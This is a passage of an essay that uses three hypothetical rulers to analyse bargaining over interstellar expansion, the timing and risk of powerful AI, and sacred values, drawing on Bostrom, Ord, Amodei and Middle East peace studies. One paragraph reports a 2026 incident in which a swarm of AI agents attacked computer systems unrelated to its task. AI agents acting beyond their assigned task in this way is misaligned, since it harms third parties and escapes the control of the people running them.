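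Ord warns that his figures depend on the standard model of cosmology. If the force behind the accelerating expansion grew stronger with time, it could eventually tear galaxies apart and leave Ben less time. If the acceleration faded enough, no galaxy would be permanently out of reach, and he would lose even less by waiting.

The main risk of waiting is political. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 each century that Ben loses power or that a war kills everyone. Over 10,000 years the chance adds up to about 9.5%, an expected loss nearly 50,000 times as large as his loss from the expansion of space. He would also have to be extremely patient. If he valued each year even 0.1% less than the one before, a universe that began 10,000 years late would be worth less than 1/20,000 as much to him as one that began now. A moratorium is therefore good for Ben only if it leaves him secure. If it also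 gave the rulers time to make a war or a disastrous launch less likely, the reduction in risk would soon outweigh the loss from waiting.

A moratorium helps Ada if she mainly fears that expansion will be rushed, or if she hopes to change Ben's mind. If she wants all of space left empty forever, it only delays expansion.

Ada might do better by asking to extend the ban when it ran out. Ben would lose as few galaxies in each further 10,000 years of waiting as in the first. After a thousand extensions he would have waited ten million years and lost about 0.2% of his galaxies, and he would have no better reason to refuse the next one. If he were patient and judged each request separately, he might never leave. He should therefore insist that the ban end on a fixed date unless all three rulers vote to extend it, while Ada would want it to continue unless all three voted to lift it.

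Cleo loses nothing by waiting, provided that the ban leaves her free to use the solar system.

### A price for staying home

Ada could offer Ben something in return for giving up the stars for good, but she owns very little that he would accept. By Ord's estimates, all the stars in the reachable universe together shine about a hundred billion billion times as brightly as the Sun. If Ben wants as many happy minds as possible, the whole solar system would be a poor substitute. If a few trillion would satisfy him, she could probably give him room for them near home.

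Peace may be the most valuable thing she can offer Ben. If the alternative were a war with a 10% chance of killing everyone, avoiding it would be worth as much to him as avoiding a wait of roughly 500 million years. But this offer comes close to extortion, and he might refuse it on principle.

Ben could instead offer Ada something in return for letting him expand. She may have no use for more wealth, but he can offer to do it in a way she dislikes less, for example by staying away from every planet that already has life.

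Ben may also be able to help Ada keep galaxies empty. In its essay on lasting effects, Forethought guesses that even if all life on Earth died out, there would be about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. Aliens would have just as much room if humans survived but stayed at home, so a ban on launches might give Ada only about an even chance that the galaxies stay empty. Suppose Ben offered to guard 60% of the galaxies and keep them empty forever, in return for using the other 40%. Ada should accept if she wants as many empty galaxies as possible and his guards would succeed. She would refuse if she objects to humans, or anything humans have made, going there at all.

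### Dangers that could reach Earth

Ada could object to expansion without caring about the stars. The essay *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long term future* argues that settlers might set off disasters that could destroy a whole galaxy, for example by releasing self-copying machines that hunt down life, or by creating "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. The worst case is vacuum decay. Physicists can't rule out that empty space could drop into a more stable state. If that happened in one place, the change would spread at about the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, with no possible defence or warning.

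If each settlement had a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of starting vacuum decay, a hundred billion settlements would together have about a 10% chance per century. Spreading out therefore increases this risk, although it protects people from an asteroid, which can hit only one planet.

The danger may not exist. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* doesn't treat any item on its list as both certainly real and certainly able to end a galactic civilisation. One commenter on the essay argues that a disaster on this scale is possible only if current physics is badly wrong, which is a good reason to think it unlikely. But Ada would be risking Earth on physics that nobody has tested under such conditions, and she would gain nothing by taking the risk.

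Another reply in the discussion of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* is that ships flying apart at nearly the speed of light would end up out of one another's reach, so no single disaster could destroy them all. This should reassure Ben, who would lose only some of his galaxies, but not Ada, who lives in one place.

Distance could protect Ada, though, if Ben settled only the far galaxies. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) counts both journeys and messages against the distance that light can still cover, which is 16.5 billion light years. If a ship flies more than half that distance at nearly the speed of light, neither a light signal nor vacuum decay from its destination could ever reach Earth. Seven eighths of the reachable galaxies lie beyond the halfway point. If Ben gave up the nearer eighth and his ships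 caused no accident on the way, nothing that happened in his settlements could ever harm Ada. She'd also never know whether he was keeping any promise about how he ran them.

Ben would resist giving up so much if a smaller concession, such as agreeing to strict rules before anyone left, could make expansion safe. Forethought calls people "destroyers" if they would wreck everything given the chance, because they want to or because they are reckless enough to threaten it. It guesses, admittedly wildly, that between one person in 100 million and one in 10,000 is like this. The chance that three rulers chosen at random would include one is then at most about 0.03%. Even so, the others could refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without a commitment they could check.

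Forethought's essay on lasting effects describes how such a treaty might work between countries. Each side would use AI for policing and defence that aims to enforce the treaty, and each could examine the other's AI to confirm this. According to the essay, this is possible in principle if researchers learn to understand the inner workings of AI systems well enough.

It addresses the fear that one of the three rulers is a destroyer well, since they can inspect one another before departure. It works less well for the settlements, which could contain trillions of minds that don't exist yet, because the rules would have to bind all of them and any AI they built later. The inspection could also be difficult. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a gram of diamond could store all the data in the world at the time they wrote, plus a record of the brain connections of everyone in Britain. Ada's inspectors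 would have to be sure that nothing dangerous was hidden in a 30-gram machine.

### Who gets there first

Ada can insist on a moratorium, a border or inspections only while she can stop Ben from expanding into space until he agrees. Whoever first builds industry in space may be able to ignore the others or dictate terms to them.

*3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that solar collectors could give one actor such a lead. A swarm like Armstrong and Sandberg's would grow slowly at first and then extremely fast. In the essay's model, whoever starts first would have about five times as much energy as its rival after some 36 years. A rival who started four years late would need about 80 times the original investment to catch up, or $40 billion if the leader had spent $500 million. The leader might also pass the project off as asteroid mining for a while, though the essay puts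 the chance of this working at only about 20%. Sharing the Sun could be difficult too, since anyone could put collectors closer to it and shade a rival's.

Commenters on the essay reasonably object that anyone who could build such machines in space could also build them on Earth, and that no serious rival would wait four years to start. They add that growth on Earth might settle the contest before space mattered, and that much of the technology doesn't exist yet. The lead could be decisive if the essay's growth rates are right, but those rates come from a model of machines that nobody has built.

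Competition for a lead near Earth has already begun. In a November 2026 podcast that Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter summarises, the researchers Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity, and whether the country could use that lead to shut rivals out of space. Rivals might respond by jamming or hacking satellites or attacking launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to develop the ability to shut others out but refrain from using it. The lead may belong to a company rather than a government. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) compares SpaceX with the East India Company, which also gained great power on a distant frontier where the law was unclear. On a smaller scale, according to the Belfer Center's *New space race*, the first countries to reach places such as the Moon's south pole,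 which probably has ice, can gain influence over who uses them later.

This means Ada could be most likely to lose the stars if she stays out of space. If she leaves the solar system's industry to Ben, he'll be able to launch ships and she won't be able to stop him. Cleo could cause the same problem unintentionally if she built a swarm of solar collectors to run her medical research, because anyone who later took control of the swarm could use it to launch ships. A ban on leaving the solar system would be much stronger if it also limited how much of the Sun's power any one ruler could control, and if the rulers agreed on it before the first collectors went up.

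## Can a dispute over AI development and its risks be split?

Even if they banned leaving the solar system, Ada, Ben and Cleo would still disagree about what to build inside it. Cleo wants the most powerful AI as soon as possible, Ben would rather wait, and Ada would stop early. Letting each ruler run AI research at his or her own speed on his or her own land would work badly, because a disaster in Cleo's laboratory could kill Ada and Ben too. But the rulers could settle a good part of the dispute by dividing the timetable, the uses of AI and what it produces.

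### Three laboratories, one disaster

A shared risk endangers every ruler, whichever of them causes it. Ada can keep Ben's computers off her land, but a border does little against an AI that copies itself across networks or designs a virus. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), an essay by the head of Anthropic, describes a small incident in 2026 that suggests how this might start. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with its task. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

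Suppose three rulers each build powerful AI separately, and each project has an independent 5% chance of killing everyone. The chance that all three go well is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, so everyone faces about a 14% chance of dying. A single joint project would carry a 5% chance, so dividing AI development along with territory would nearly triple the risk.

The true combined risk depends on why projects fail. If all three laboratories used the same design, they would probably share any flaw, and the risk would stay closer to 5%. A well-behaved AI that was built first might also stop a badly behaved one.

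Each ruler may still have a reason to build, even if all three would be better off if nobody did. Suppose that having his own powerful AI would make everything Ben has worth 8% more to him. If he builds, he gets 0.95 × 1.08, or about 1.03 times what he would have had otherwise, whatever the others do. The same is true for Ada and Cleo. But if all three build, each ends up with 0.86 × 1.08, or about 0.93 times what they would have had if nobody built. The law often handles dangerous activities by making people pay for the damage afterwards, but nobody could collect damages after an extinction, so any rule or payment has to be in place beforehand.

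### The same odds, opposite choices

A joint project would avoid the extra risk, but the rulers would have to agree on when to launch it. Suppose all three accept that launching today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that fifty years of safety work would cut this to 2%. As with the lower risk considered earlier, Ben would wait, because waiting would lose him only fifty years out of a billion.

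Cleo has about ten years left, or a thousand if AI succeeds. If she had to choose between launching now and never launching, she would compare ten years with a thousand years multiplied by the chance of survival. Launching gives her more expected years whenever the risk is below 99%.

Her 99% limit depends on how much she values distant years. If she valued each year 3% less than the one before, her limit would fall to about 74%, still far more risk than Ben would accept. Her calculation also counts only her own life. At a risk of 98%, she would be endangering everyone on Earth for a 2% chance of her own long life, and most people would call that monstrous even if they agreed with her arithmetic.

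In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also points out that selfish people who value their own survival should gamble more, so spreading safety techniques may not always make the world safer. If Cleo's AI were 99.5% likely to kill everyone, she wouldn't launch it. If Ben then gave her a technique that halved the risk, she would, and everyone would face a risk of about 50%.

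### How long each ruler would wait

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes Cleo's kind of calculation for everyone now alive, where superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. He counts only how long and how well existing people live, and deliberately leaves out future generations and digital minds. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that if superintelligence goes well, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching then gives people more years on average than never launching, as long as the risk of extinction is below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the risk would have to be below about 33%. He compares launching to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

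People can also launch later, when the AI is safer, though some will die while they wait. In Bostrom's simplest model of timing, the risk from AI falls by a fixed proportion each year. The table applies his formula with a fall of about 4.5% a year, enough to cut a 20% risk to 2% in fifty years. It also uses a 1% chance per century that something other than AI ruins Ben's plans.

| Who decides | Yearly chance of missing out by waiting | Waiting pays only if today's risk is above | Best wait if today's risk is 20% |
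|---|---|---|---|
| Cleo | 10% | about 68% | none |
| An average person | 2.5% | about 34% | none |
| Ben | 0.01% | about 0.2% | about 98 years |

At first, waiting a year cuts the risk by less than one percentage point. Cleo has a one-in-ten chance of dying during that year, before the launch, while Ben loses almost nothing by waiting.

Bostrom's fuller models allow for impatience, a better quality of life after the launch, and people valuing a tenth extra century of life less than the first. The best delay is still usually a few years at most, unless the starting risk is very high and safety work improves matters slowly but steadily. He also notes that people's interests conflict, since those who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than those who are young and comfortable.

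His 2003 paper counted everyone who might ever live and judged very long delays worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. The two results are consistent, and they show that the choice of whose lives to count can matter more than the estimate of the danger.

Ben wouldn't wait indefinitely, because other dangers could strike in the meantime. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delay tends to make humanity safer if AI is the main danger, but can make it less safe if engineered diseases or other new technologies are the greater danger, since superintelligence might protect people from them. With Ben's figures, a fifty-year wait stops being worthwhile if those other dangers have more than an 18% chance of ending everything in that time.

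Old age alone doesn't determine what someone will choose. Haggstrom, writing at 58 in *full speed ahead*, finds the case for haste abhorrent in present circumstances and says the race towards superintelligence threatens his own chances of reaching 65.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers wealth as well as survival. As Bostrom describes the model, a planner decides how many years to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. In a simple version with illustrative figures, AI makes everyone 10% richer each year, with a 1% chance each year of killing them all, and people initially value a year of life at six times their annual spending. The 1% risk is then as bad as a 6% loss of spending, so the 10% gain makes another year of AI worth having. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They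 should stop once they value a year of life at ten times their annual spending, because the risk then cancels out the gain.

When they should stop depends on how quickly extra money loses value as income rises. If doubling someone's income halves what the next dollar is worth, they should run the AI for 40 years and accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction. If doubling it cuts the next dollar's worth to a quarter, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%.

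Rulers who already have more than they can spend should therefore be unwilling to risk much for growth. According to Bostrom, Jones also finds that people should tolerate far more risk if AI lowers death rates too. Cleo is in a hurry because she wants to live longer, and the other two can use that.

### When they disagree about the danger

The rulers may also estimate the risk differently. One launch is enough to expose everybody, so the most optimistic ruler effectively decides for all three. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this leads to too many launches even if everyone wants only the common good.

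Suppose launching would be a mistake, and each of three well-meaning rulers independently has a 20% chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. The chance that somebody launches is about 49% if each can act alone, about 10% if they take a majority vote, and under 1% if all three must agree. The "principle of conformity" in the paper's title would discourage people in this position from acting alone.

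Requiring everyone to agree can also block a good launch. If launching is right and each ruler has an 80% chance of seeing that, all three will agree only about half the time, while a majority will be in favour about 90% of the time. A majority vote therefore looks like the best way to pool three honest opinions, but it works less well for Ada, Ben and Cleo, because Ada would vote against a launch she thought safe and Cleo would vote for one she thought would probably fail.

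*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. The objection is fair for most lone decisions, since people who ignored the majority have often been right. But history can't include a case in which someone acting alone killed everyone, because nobody would have been left to record it.

Better evidence would bring honest estimates closer together, though perhaps slowly. In one of Bostrom's models, an AI with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each safety test 20% of the time, and one with a 10% chance fails 10% of the time. Ten passes in a row would favour the lower estimate by only about three to one. Tests like these are good at exposing an AI that is almost certain to kill everyone, but they do little to distinguish between similar levels of risk. People who disagree about facts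 can sometimes bet on them, but nobody could collect on a bet that AI would cause human extinction. The difference hardly matters to Cleo, because 10% and 20% are both far below her limit.

### Racing

Rulers with separate laboratories may also race. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first AI, which they assume will be powerful enough to transform the world. A team can finish sooner by skimping on safety. Adding teams or increasing the hostility between them can make a disaster more likely, especially if risk-taking matters more than skill in deciding who wins.

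Suppose Ada and Ben are level in a race to build AI. If both take every precaution, each has an even chance of finishing first, and nothing goes wrong. If only Ben skips some tests, he is certain to finish first, but there is a 10% chance that his AI kills everyone. Ben values a safe win for himself at 1 and extinction at 0. If he values a safe win for Ada at 0.9, being careful gives him 0.95 on average and skipping the tests gives him 0.9, so he is careful. If he values her win at only 0.5, being careful gives him 0.75, so he skips the tests. If he thinks her win would be as bad as extinction, he should accept any risk up to 50%.

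The rulers could reduce the danger by dividing other things. They could agree, before anyone starts, that whoever builds the first powerful AI must use it to give Ada her Earth, Ben his agreed share of the galaxies and Cleo her medicine. Each of them would then lose much less if someone else won the race, so they would have less reason to skip precautions. Cleo should be the easiest to satisfy, since she doesn't mind who finds the medicine as long as it comes in time. But the deal won't reduce hostility unless Ada and Ben expect the winner to honour it, and they would first have to settle their dispute about the stars.

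Armstrong and his colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger rises as teams learn more about one another's progress. A likely reason is that a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows it could win by taking a little less care over safety. If that is right, inspections could add to the danger. Ada's inspectors could check that Ben was obeying a limit on his computers, but they would also tell her how far behind she was.

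Even a patient ruler may hurry because he doesn't trust the others to be careful. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) explains Anthropic's position by saying that stopping alone is a bad bet if you think a rapid launch has an 80% chance of going well in your hands and a 60% chance in anyone else's. Ben might reason the same way about Cleo and launch fifty years before he thinks anyone should.

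### Splitting the timetable

The rulers could choose any launch date between the ones they prefer, but meeting in the middle would give Cleo almost nothing. If she wants to launch this year and Ben in a century, the midpoint is fifty years away, and she would have less than a 1% chance of living to see it. Even a five-year wait would cut her chance of living to see a successful launch from 80% to about 50%, while raising Ben's chance of success by only about four percentage points.

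A shorter wait at the right moment might suit both of them. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after researchers have a finished system, because they can then test it and use it to help with the work. Suppose the first year of such work cut the risk from 20% to 8%. Cleo would have a 90% chance of surviving the year and then a 92% chance that the launch went well, or about 83% in all, compared with 80% if she launched at once. If a second year cut the risk only from 8% to 6%, she would want to launch and Ben would want to keep working. They could therefore agree to the policy Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", developing AI quickly and then pausing for a year.

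Ada might then keep extending the pause, just as she might keep extending a ban on starships. Bostrom worries that a short moratorium could become permanent in this way. He also warns that computers and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, so AI could leap ahead when the pause ends, which could be more dangerous than steady progress.

In November 2026, Anthropic offered a real example of a delay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that AI companies should slow down but not stop. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and make the model's behaviour more reliable. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research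 on making AI more capable. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks the six-week delay will make very little difference. In the group's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The 14-day wait could matter more, since it would apply to every new model that might speed up work on the next. In the model, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and of nearly all office work by about four. These estimates are very uncertain. But if they are even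 roughly right, Ben could bargain hard for a six-week delay in Cleo's training run and gain only about three days of extra safety, so he should ask her to slow her research as well.

The two sides in this debate disagree mainly about facts. Amodei argues in his September essay that an extra year or two of work could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, longer than the American lead over China, so he wants a deal with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that good practice and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable at all. Part of Amodei's argument also resembles Cleo's. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

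Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to slow. The rulers would have the same conflict of interest, because each would own a laboratory and have a stake in how fast AI develops.

Talks between the United States and China show how little two rivals may commit to even when they face a common danger. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November to set up "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The United States had tightened its limits on AI chip exports to China just before they met. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they also agreed that humans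 should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But neither side accepted a limit on how fast it develops AI. If Ada, Ben and Cleo signed a similar agreement, Ada would have no way to tell whether Cleo had broken it.

### Limits on what AI can do

The rulers could cap AI's abilities instead of delaying it. Ada would accept AI strong enough to keep Earth safe. Cleo needs AI strong enough to reverse ageing, and she might not care if it went no further. If that level were safe, a permanent cap just above it would satisfy both of them, but not Ben, who eventually needs very advanced AI. He might accept the cap for a few centuries, as he might accept a ban on starships.

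Nobody knows whether that level is safe. An AI that understands biology well enough to reverse ageing might also be able to design a plague. The rulers would also have to agree on how to tell when an AI had reached the limit. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research, and says that disputed judgement calls about which models are too dangerous look unavoidable at present. Computing power is much easier to measure and divide, so each ruler could have a third of an agreed total. But researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same computers, so the rulers would have to keep negotiating lower totals.

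### Medicine first

Cleo wants powerful AI only for its help against ageing, so the rulers could first use most of their computers to study ageing, with specialised systems that are weaker and safer than a superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years. They might then sensibly wait fifty years for safer AI, because about as many people would die during that wait as now die in less than ten years.

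That is a good bargain for an average person, who would have roughly a 79% chance of living through the fifty years. Cleo would have only about a 39% chance, because she would face her present risk of death for the first five years. She would need the treatment sooner, or one that made her younger instead of just slowing her decline.

If it worked, she would probably change sides. Once she could expect to live a thousand years without superintelligence, launching it would add little to her life and might kill her. The other two would no longer have to compensate her for waiting, and she would have a selfish reason to help Ben prevent a reckless launch.

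However, Bostrom doubts that AI short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly, because new medicines need long trials and then have to reach billions of people. The rulers would need to treat only one patient, who could volunteer for untested drugs. But she might die before they learned whether a treatment for ageing worked.

### Paying Cleo to wait

If the medicine isn't ready in time, Ada and Ben could offer her something else, but it would have to reach her soon, and she already has all the houses and servants she could want. A five-year wait would cut her chance of a thousand-year life by about 30 percentage points, an average loss of about 300 years. The only comparable thing Ben can give her is a better chance of surviving.

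Cleo might accept a promise about what happens after her death if she cared about something besides herself. Bostrom notes that an old person with a beloved grandchild may prefer a later AI launch than would be best for that person alone. Ben could offer to look after Cleo's grandchildren for as long as the stars last, but such an offer wouldn't persuade her if she cares only about her own life.

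Ada and Ben could also help Cleo with safety work. If they assigned all their researchers to her project and cut the risk from 20% to 5% in a year, her chance of living to see a successful launch would rise from 80% to about 86%, so she would gladly wait that long. This is probably the best offer they have, because it makes all three safer. The offer stops working once the easy improvements run out, and Cleo might take the help and then launch early.

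If none of this persuades Cleo, Ada and Ben could join forces and fight to stop her. Suppose they have an 80% chance of winning, and the war has a 10% chance of killing everyone. If they won, they would wait fifty years and launch at a risk of 2%. If they lost, Cleo would launch at once. Ben's chance of a good outcome would be about 85%, against 80% if he let her launch now, so a war could make sense for him. It would be terrible for Cleo, whose chance of a thousand-year life would fall to about 14%.

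If the risk falls as before, agreeing to wait any length of time between about seven and seventeen years would be better for both of them than a war. A ten-year wait, for example, would give Ben an 87% chance of success. Cleo would have about a 30% chance of living to see it, and on every day of those ten years she would do better to launch in secret.

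## What has happened when people would not trade over their deepest aims?

Cleo would accept a large enough offer, even if the others would struggle to make it, but Ada may refuse any offer. A sacred value is one that its holder refuses to exchange for money or material goods. Surveys in the Middle East suggest that offering more to people who hold sacred values can make them angrier, while a gesture that is painful for the other side to make seems to help a little. History is more encouraging about dividing territory between rivals with different creeds, though the peace has tended to last only while neither side could overrule the other. Two Roman emperors kept such a peace for ten years, and the American states for about forty.

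### Offers that backfired

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, presented hypothetical peace deals to 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All of them opposed the compromises in the deals, but some, whom the researchers called moral absolutists, rejected any compromise on the issue, however much their people would gain. Among the settlers, 46% would never give up any of the Land of Israel, and more than 80% of the refugees would never give up the right to return to their families' former homes in Israel. Among the students, 54% were absolutists about both Jerusalem and the right of return.

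Each person read one of three versions of a deal, chosen at random. In one experiment with settlers, the basic version was that Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank to a Palestinian state and accept no refugees. The second version added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. The third included no money, but the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them. That concession changed almost nothing in practice, because the basic deal already kept the refugees out of Israel.

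Adding $100 billion to the deal made settlers who weren't absolutists dislike it less, as you would expect from people who merely dislike losing land. It made the absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence against the deal. Students reacted similarly when $1,000 a year for every Palestinian family was added to a deal that took away Palestinian sovereignty over East Jerusalem. Offering settlers a life of peace and prosperity without the threat of war or terrorism, instead of money, also backfired.

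The symbolic concession had the opposite effect. Among absolutist students, it roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust. Among absolutist refugees, it roughly halved the odds of feeling joy at the news of a suicide attack, and among settlers, it cut the odds of intense support for violence to about a quarter. The concession didn't make people more confident that the deal would work, so they weren't simply treating it as a sign that the other side would keep its word.

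People who were less angry about a deal would not necessarily have accepted it, and nobody in the study had to live with one. Some of the evidence about violence is people's predictions of what their own side would support, which is weaker than evidence of what they would do themselves. But the main result came from several experiments on both sides of the conflict, and it's hard to explain if everyone would give up their deepest aims for a large enough offer.

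Ben's test of Ada's sincerity could therefore backfire. He offers to double her share of Earth if she lets his ships go, but if she holds the stars sacred, the offer may insult her and make the next conversation harder. He might do better to offer a concession that is painful for him to make. He thinks leaving any galaxy empty is a terrible waste, so he could formally renounce his claim to the Milky Way and its neighbours. He would lose hardly any galaxies, but he would be publicly giving up on a duty he believes in.

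The size of a payment can also change what it means. Atran and Axelrod (2008), in *Reframing Sacred Values*, describe interviews with families and supporters of Palestinian suicide bombers about how much their society should pay a bomber's family. People found 10,000 dinars more acceptable than 100,000, and a million much less acceptable than either. They explained that a small sum could replace lost wages or a house that Israel had demolished, while a large one would make it look as if the bomber had died for money. So if Ada did accept compensation, a modest payment for a particular loss might work better than half of Ben's wealth.

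People may sometimes trade over their sacred values. In earlier laboratory experiments, mostly on American students, people were outraged by offers of money but could sometimes trade one sacred value for another, and some would compromise if enough lives were at stake. Some psychologists therefore call these values "pseudo-sacred". Atran (2025), in *What Sustains Wars*, a review of research on why people keep fighting, replies that in real wars he has met people who would sacrifice even their families. Both views may be right about different people, since students may never have had to find out what they would die for.

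### Fifty-five deals

In *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, Cavatorta, Groom and Sher (2025) found that Israelis and Palestinians had quite a lot to bargain over, although the surveys of absolutists suggest otherwise. In spring 2022 they surveyed 679 Israelis and 1,197 Palestinians, chosen to represent the two populations. Each deal covered eight issues, including settlements, prisoners, water and the location of the capitals. On each issue, a deal either kept the current arrangement or changed it in one specified way, which makes 256 possible deals. Each person ranked eight of them from best to worst, then placed the status quo in the ranking. From these rankings, the researchers estimated how much each public liked or disliked each change on average, and added up the estimates for every deal.

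The Israeli and Palestinian publics both preferred 55 of the 256 deals to the status quo. In all 55, Palestinians would recognise Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people, a concession close to one that had outraged absolutist students fifteen years earlier. The deal with the largest joint gain would also bring free movement between Israel, the West Bank and Gaza, open access to holy sites, and a release of prisoners on both sides. It would leave settlement building, military control and the capitals unchanged. Both publics preferred a deal with recognition, free movement and access to holy sites to one with recognition, an independent Palestinian state and a fairer division of water.

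The two studies can both be right because the later one works with averages. Suppose 70 people gain 1 point each from a deal and 30 lose 2 points each. The average gain is 0.1, so the deal looks acceptable, though 30 people hate it and some might fight. A quarter of the Israelis ranked the status quo above every deal they saw. The method also assumes that people will trade one issue for another, which an absolutist says she won't do.

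A government might be able to go ahead over the objections of 30 people in 100. Three rulers cannot rely on an average, because each can wreck a deal alone, but they could still use the same method of ranking packages. If each of their four disputes had only two possible outcomes, there would be 16 packages. Ada could reject every package that let ships leave and still have eight to discuss, some of which might suit Cleo very well. Ben would probably reject all eight if the ban on ships were permanent, but the rulers would then at least know that this issue, and not the other three, was keeping them apart.

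Violence seems to reduce the number of deals both sides will accept. Among Israelis who had suffered an attack or knew somebody who had, only 23 deals were acceptable to both sides (the paper gives 29 elsewhere), compared with 99 among other Israelis. Those exposed to violence objected far more strongly to freezing the settlements and somewhat more strongly to sharing Jerusalem. They were also more likely to live in settlements, so violence may not explain the whole gap, though a difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, sex and district. The survey predates Hamas's attack of October 2023 and the war in Gaza. If rulers react like these Israelis, a short fight meant to show who is stronger, and so make a deal possible, could leave fewer deals that both sides would accept.

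### When the researchers asked leaders

These experiments sampled the public, and leaders might think more coolly. In early 2007 Atran and Axelrod's team put similar trade-offs to Israeli leaders and to leaders of Hamas and its rival Fateh. Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, refused to give up the right of return for peace. When his interviewer added substantial American aid, he refused more firmly, saying "we do not sell ourselves for any amount". He thought an Israeli apology would be important, but only a beginning, because Palestinians had lost houses and land. Binyamin Netanyahu, then leader of the Israeli opposition, was asked about accepting a Palestinian state on roughly the 1967 borders in return for recognition from all the main Palestinian factions. He said "OK", but he wanted proof that the factions meant it, new Palestinian textbooks, and a border that kept Israel's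 main airport out of range of shoulder-fired missiles.

The leaders disliked the sweetener much as their publics did. A gesture made them willing to negotiate, but they then wanted material terms as well. This evidence comes from a few interviews with politicians, who had reasons to look principled, and Atran accepts that they may have been posturing.

In a better-documented case from 1951, the new state of Israel badly needed money but refused to discuss compensation from West Germany for the property of murdered Jews until the German government publicly expressed contrition. The chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, did so rather half-heartedly in a speech claiming that most Germans had abhorred the crimes. The apology was enough to change what the money was for, so it no longer offended Israel. Talks began, and German payments followed.

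Ben could make such a gesture more easily than Adenauer, since he has no voters to upset. For the same reason, Ada might doubt that he sacrificed anything by making it. After American soldiers abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, apologised but blamed a few wayward soldiers. Much of the Arab world dismissed the apology as insincere.

Atran uses this research to argue against bargaining theories like Fearon's. A commitment problem doesn't seem to explain every refusal, because people in his surveys rejected deals over holy land or national sovereignty even when told to assume that outside powers would guarantee them. He concludes that people's feelings about land can make it "effectively indivisible" even when it could physically be divided.

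Atran's account of why people fight on combines sacred values with identity fusion, a feeling of being one with a group. He found that people who had both were the most willing to make sacrifices, including fighting and dying. Ada has no group of comrades, so identity fusion may not apply to her, and Atran says his theory doesn't try to model how leaders make strategic decisions. But sacred values can be very durable. In a study of 35 Spanish prisons, convicted jihadists were as attached to their cause after an average of nearly five years as when they were sentenced, while gang members had become less attached to theirs. So Ben shouldn't count on Ada losing interest in the stars while he waits.

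### How a stake comes to look indivisible

If Ada says that nobody may ever divide the sky, she may not always have thought so. Her position might have hardened in the way Goddard describes, with leaders' own arguments making land look indivisible. Goddard's summary of her book, reprinted in Duck of Minerva's *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009), explains that leaders choose arguments that will win support at home or put pressure on an opponent, usually without meaning to start an endless conflict. But a leader whose argument appeals to one group and repels another can become unable to admit that the other side has any legitimate claim, and by then a compromise looks like a betrayal. Goddard adds in *Uncommon Ground* (2006) that other arguments can connect people on both sides and let each recognise the other's claim.

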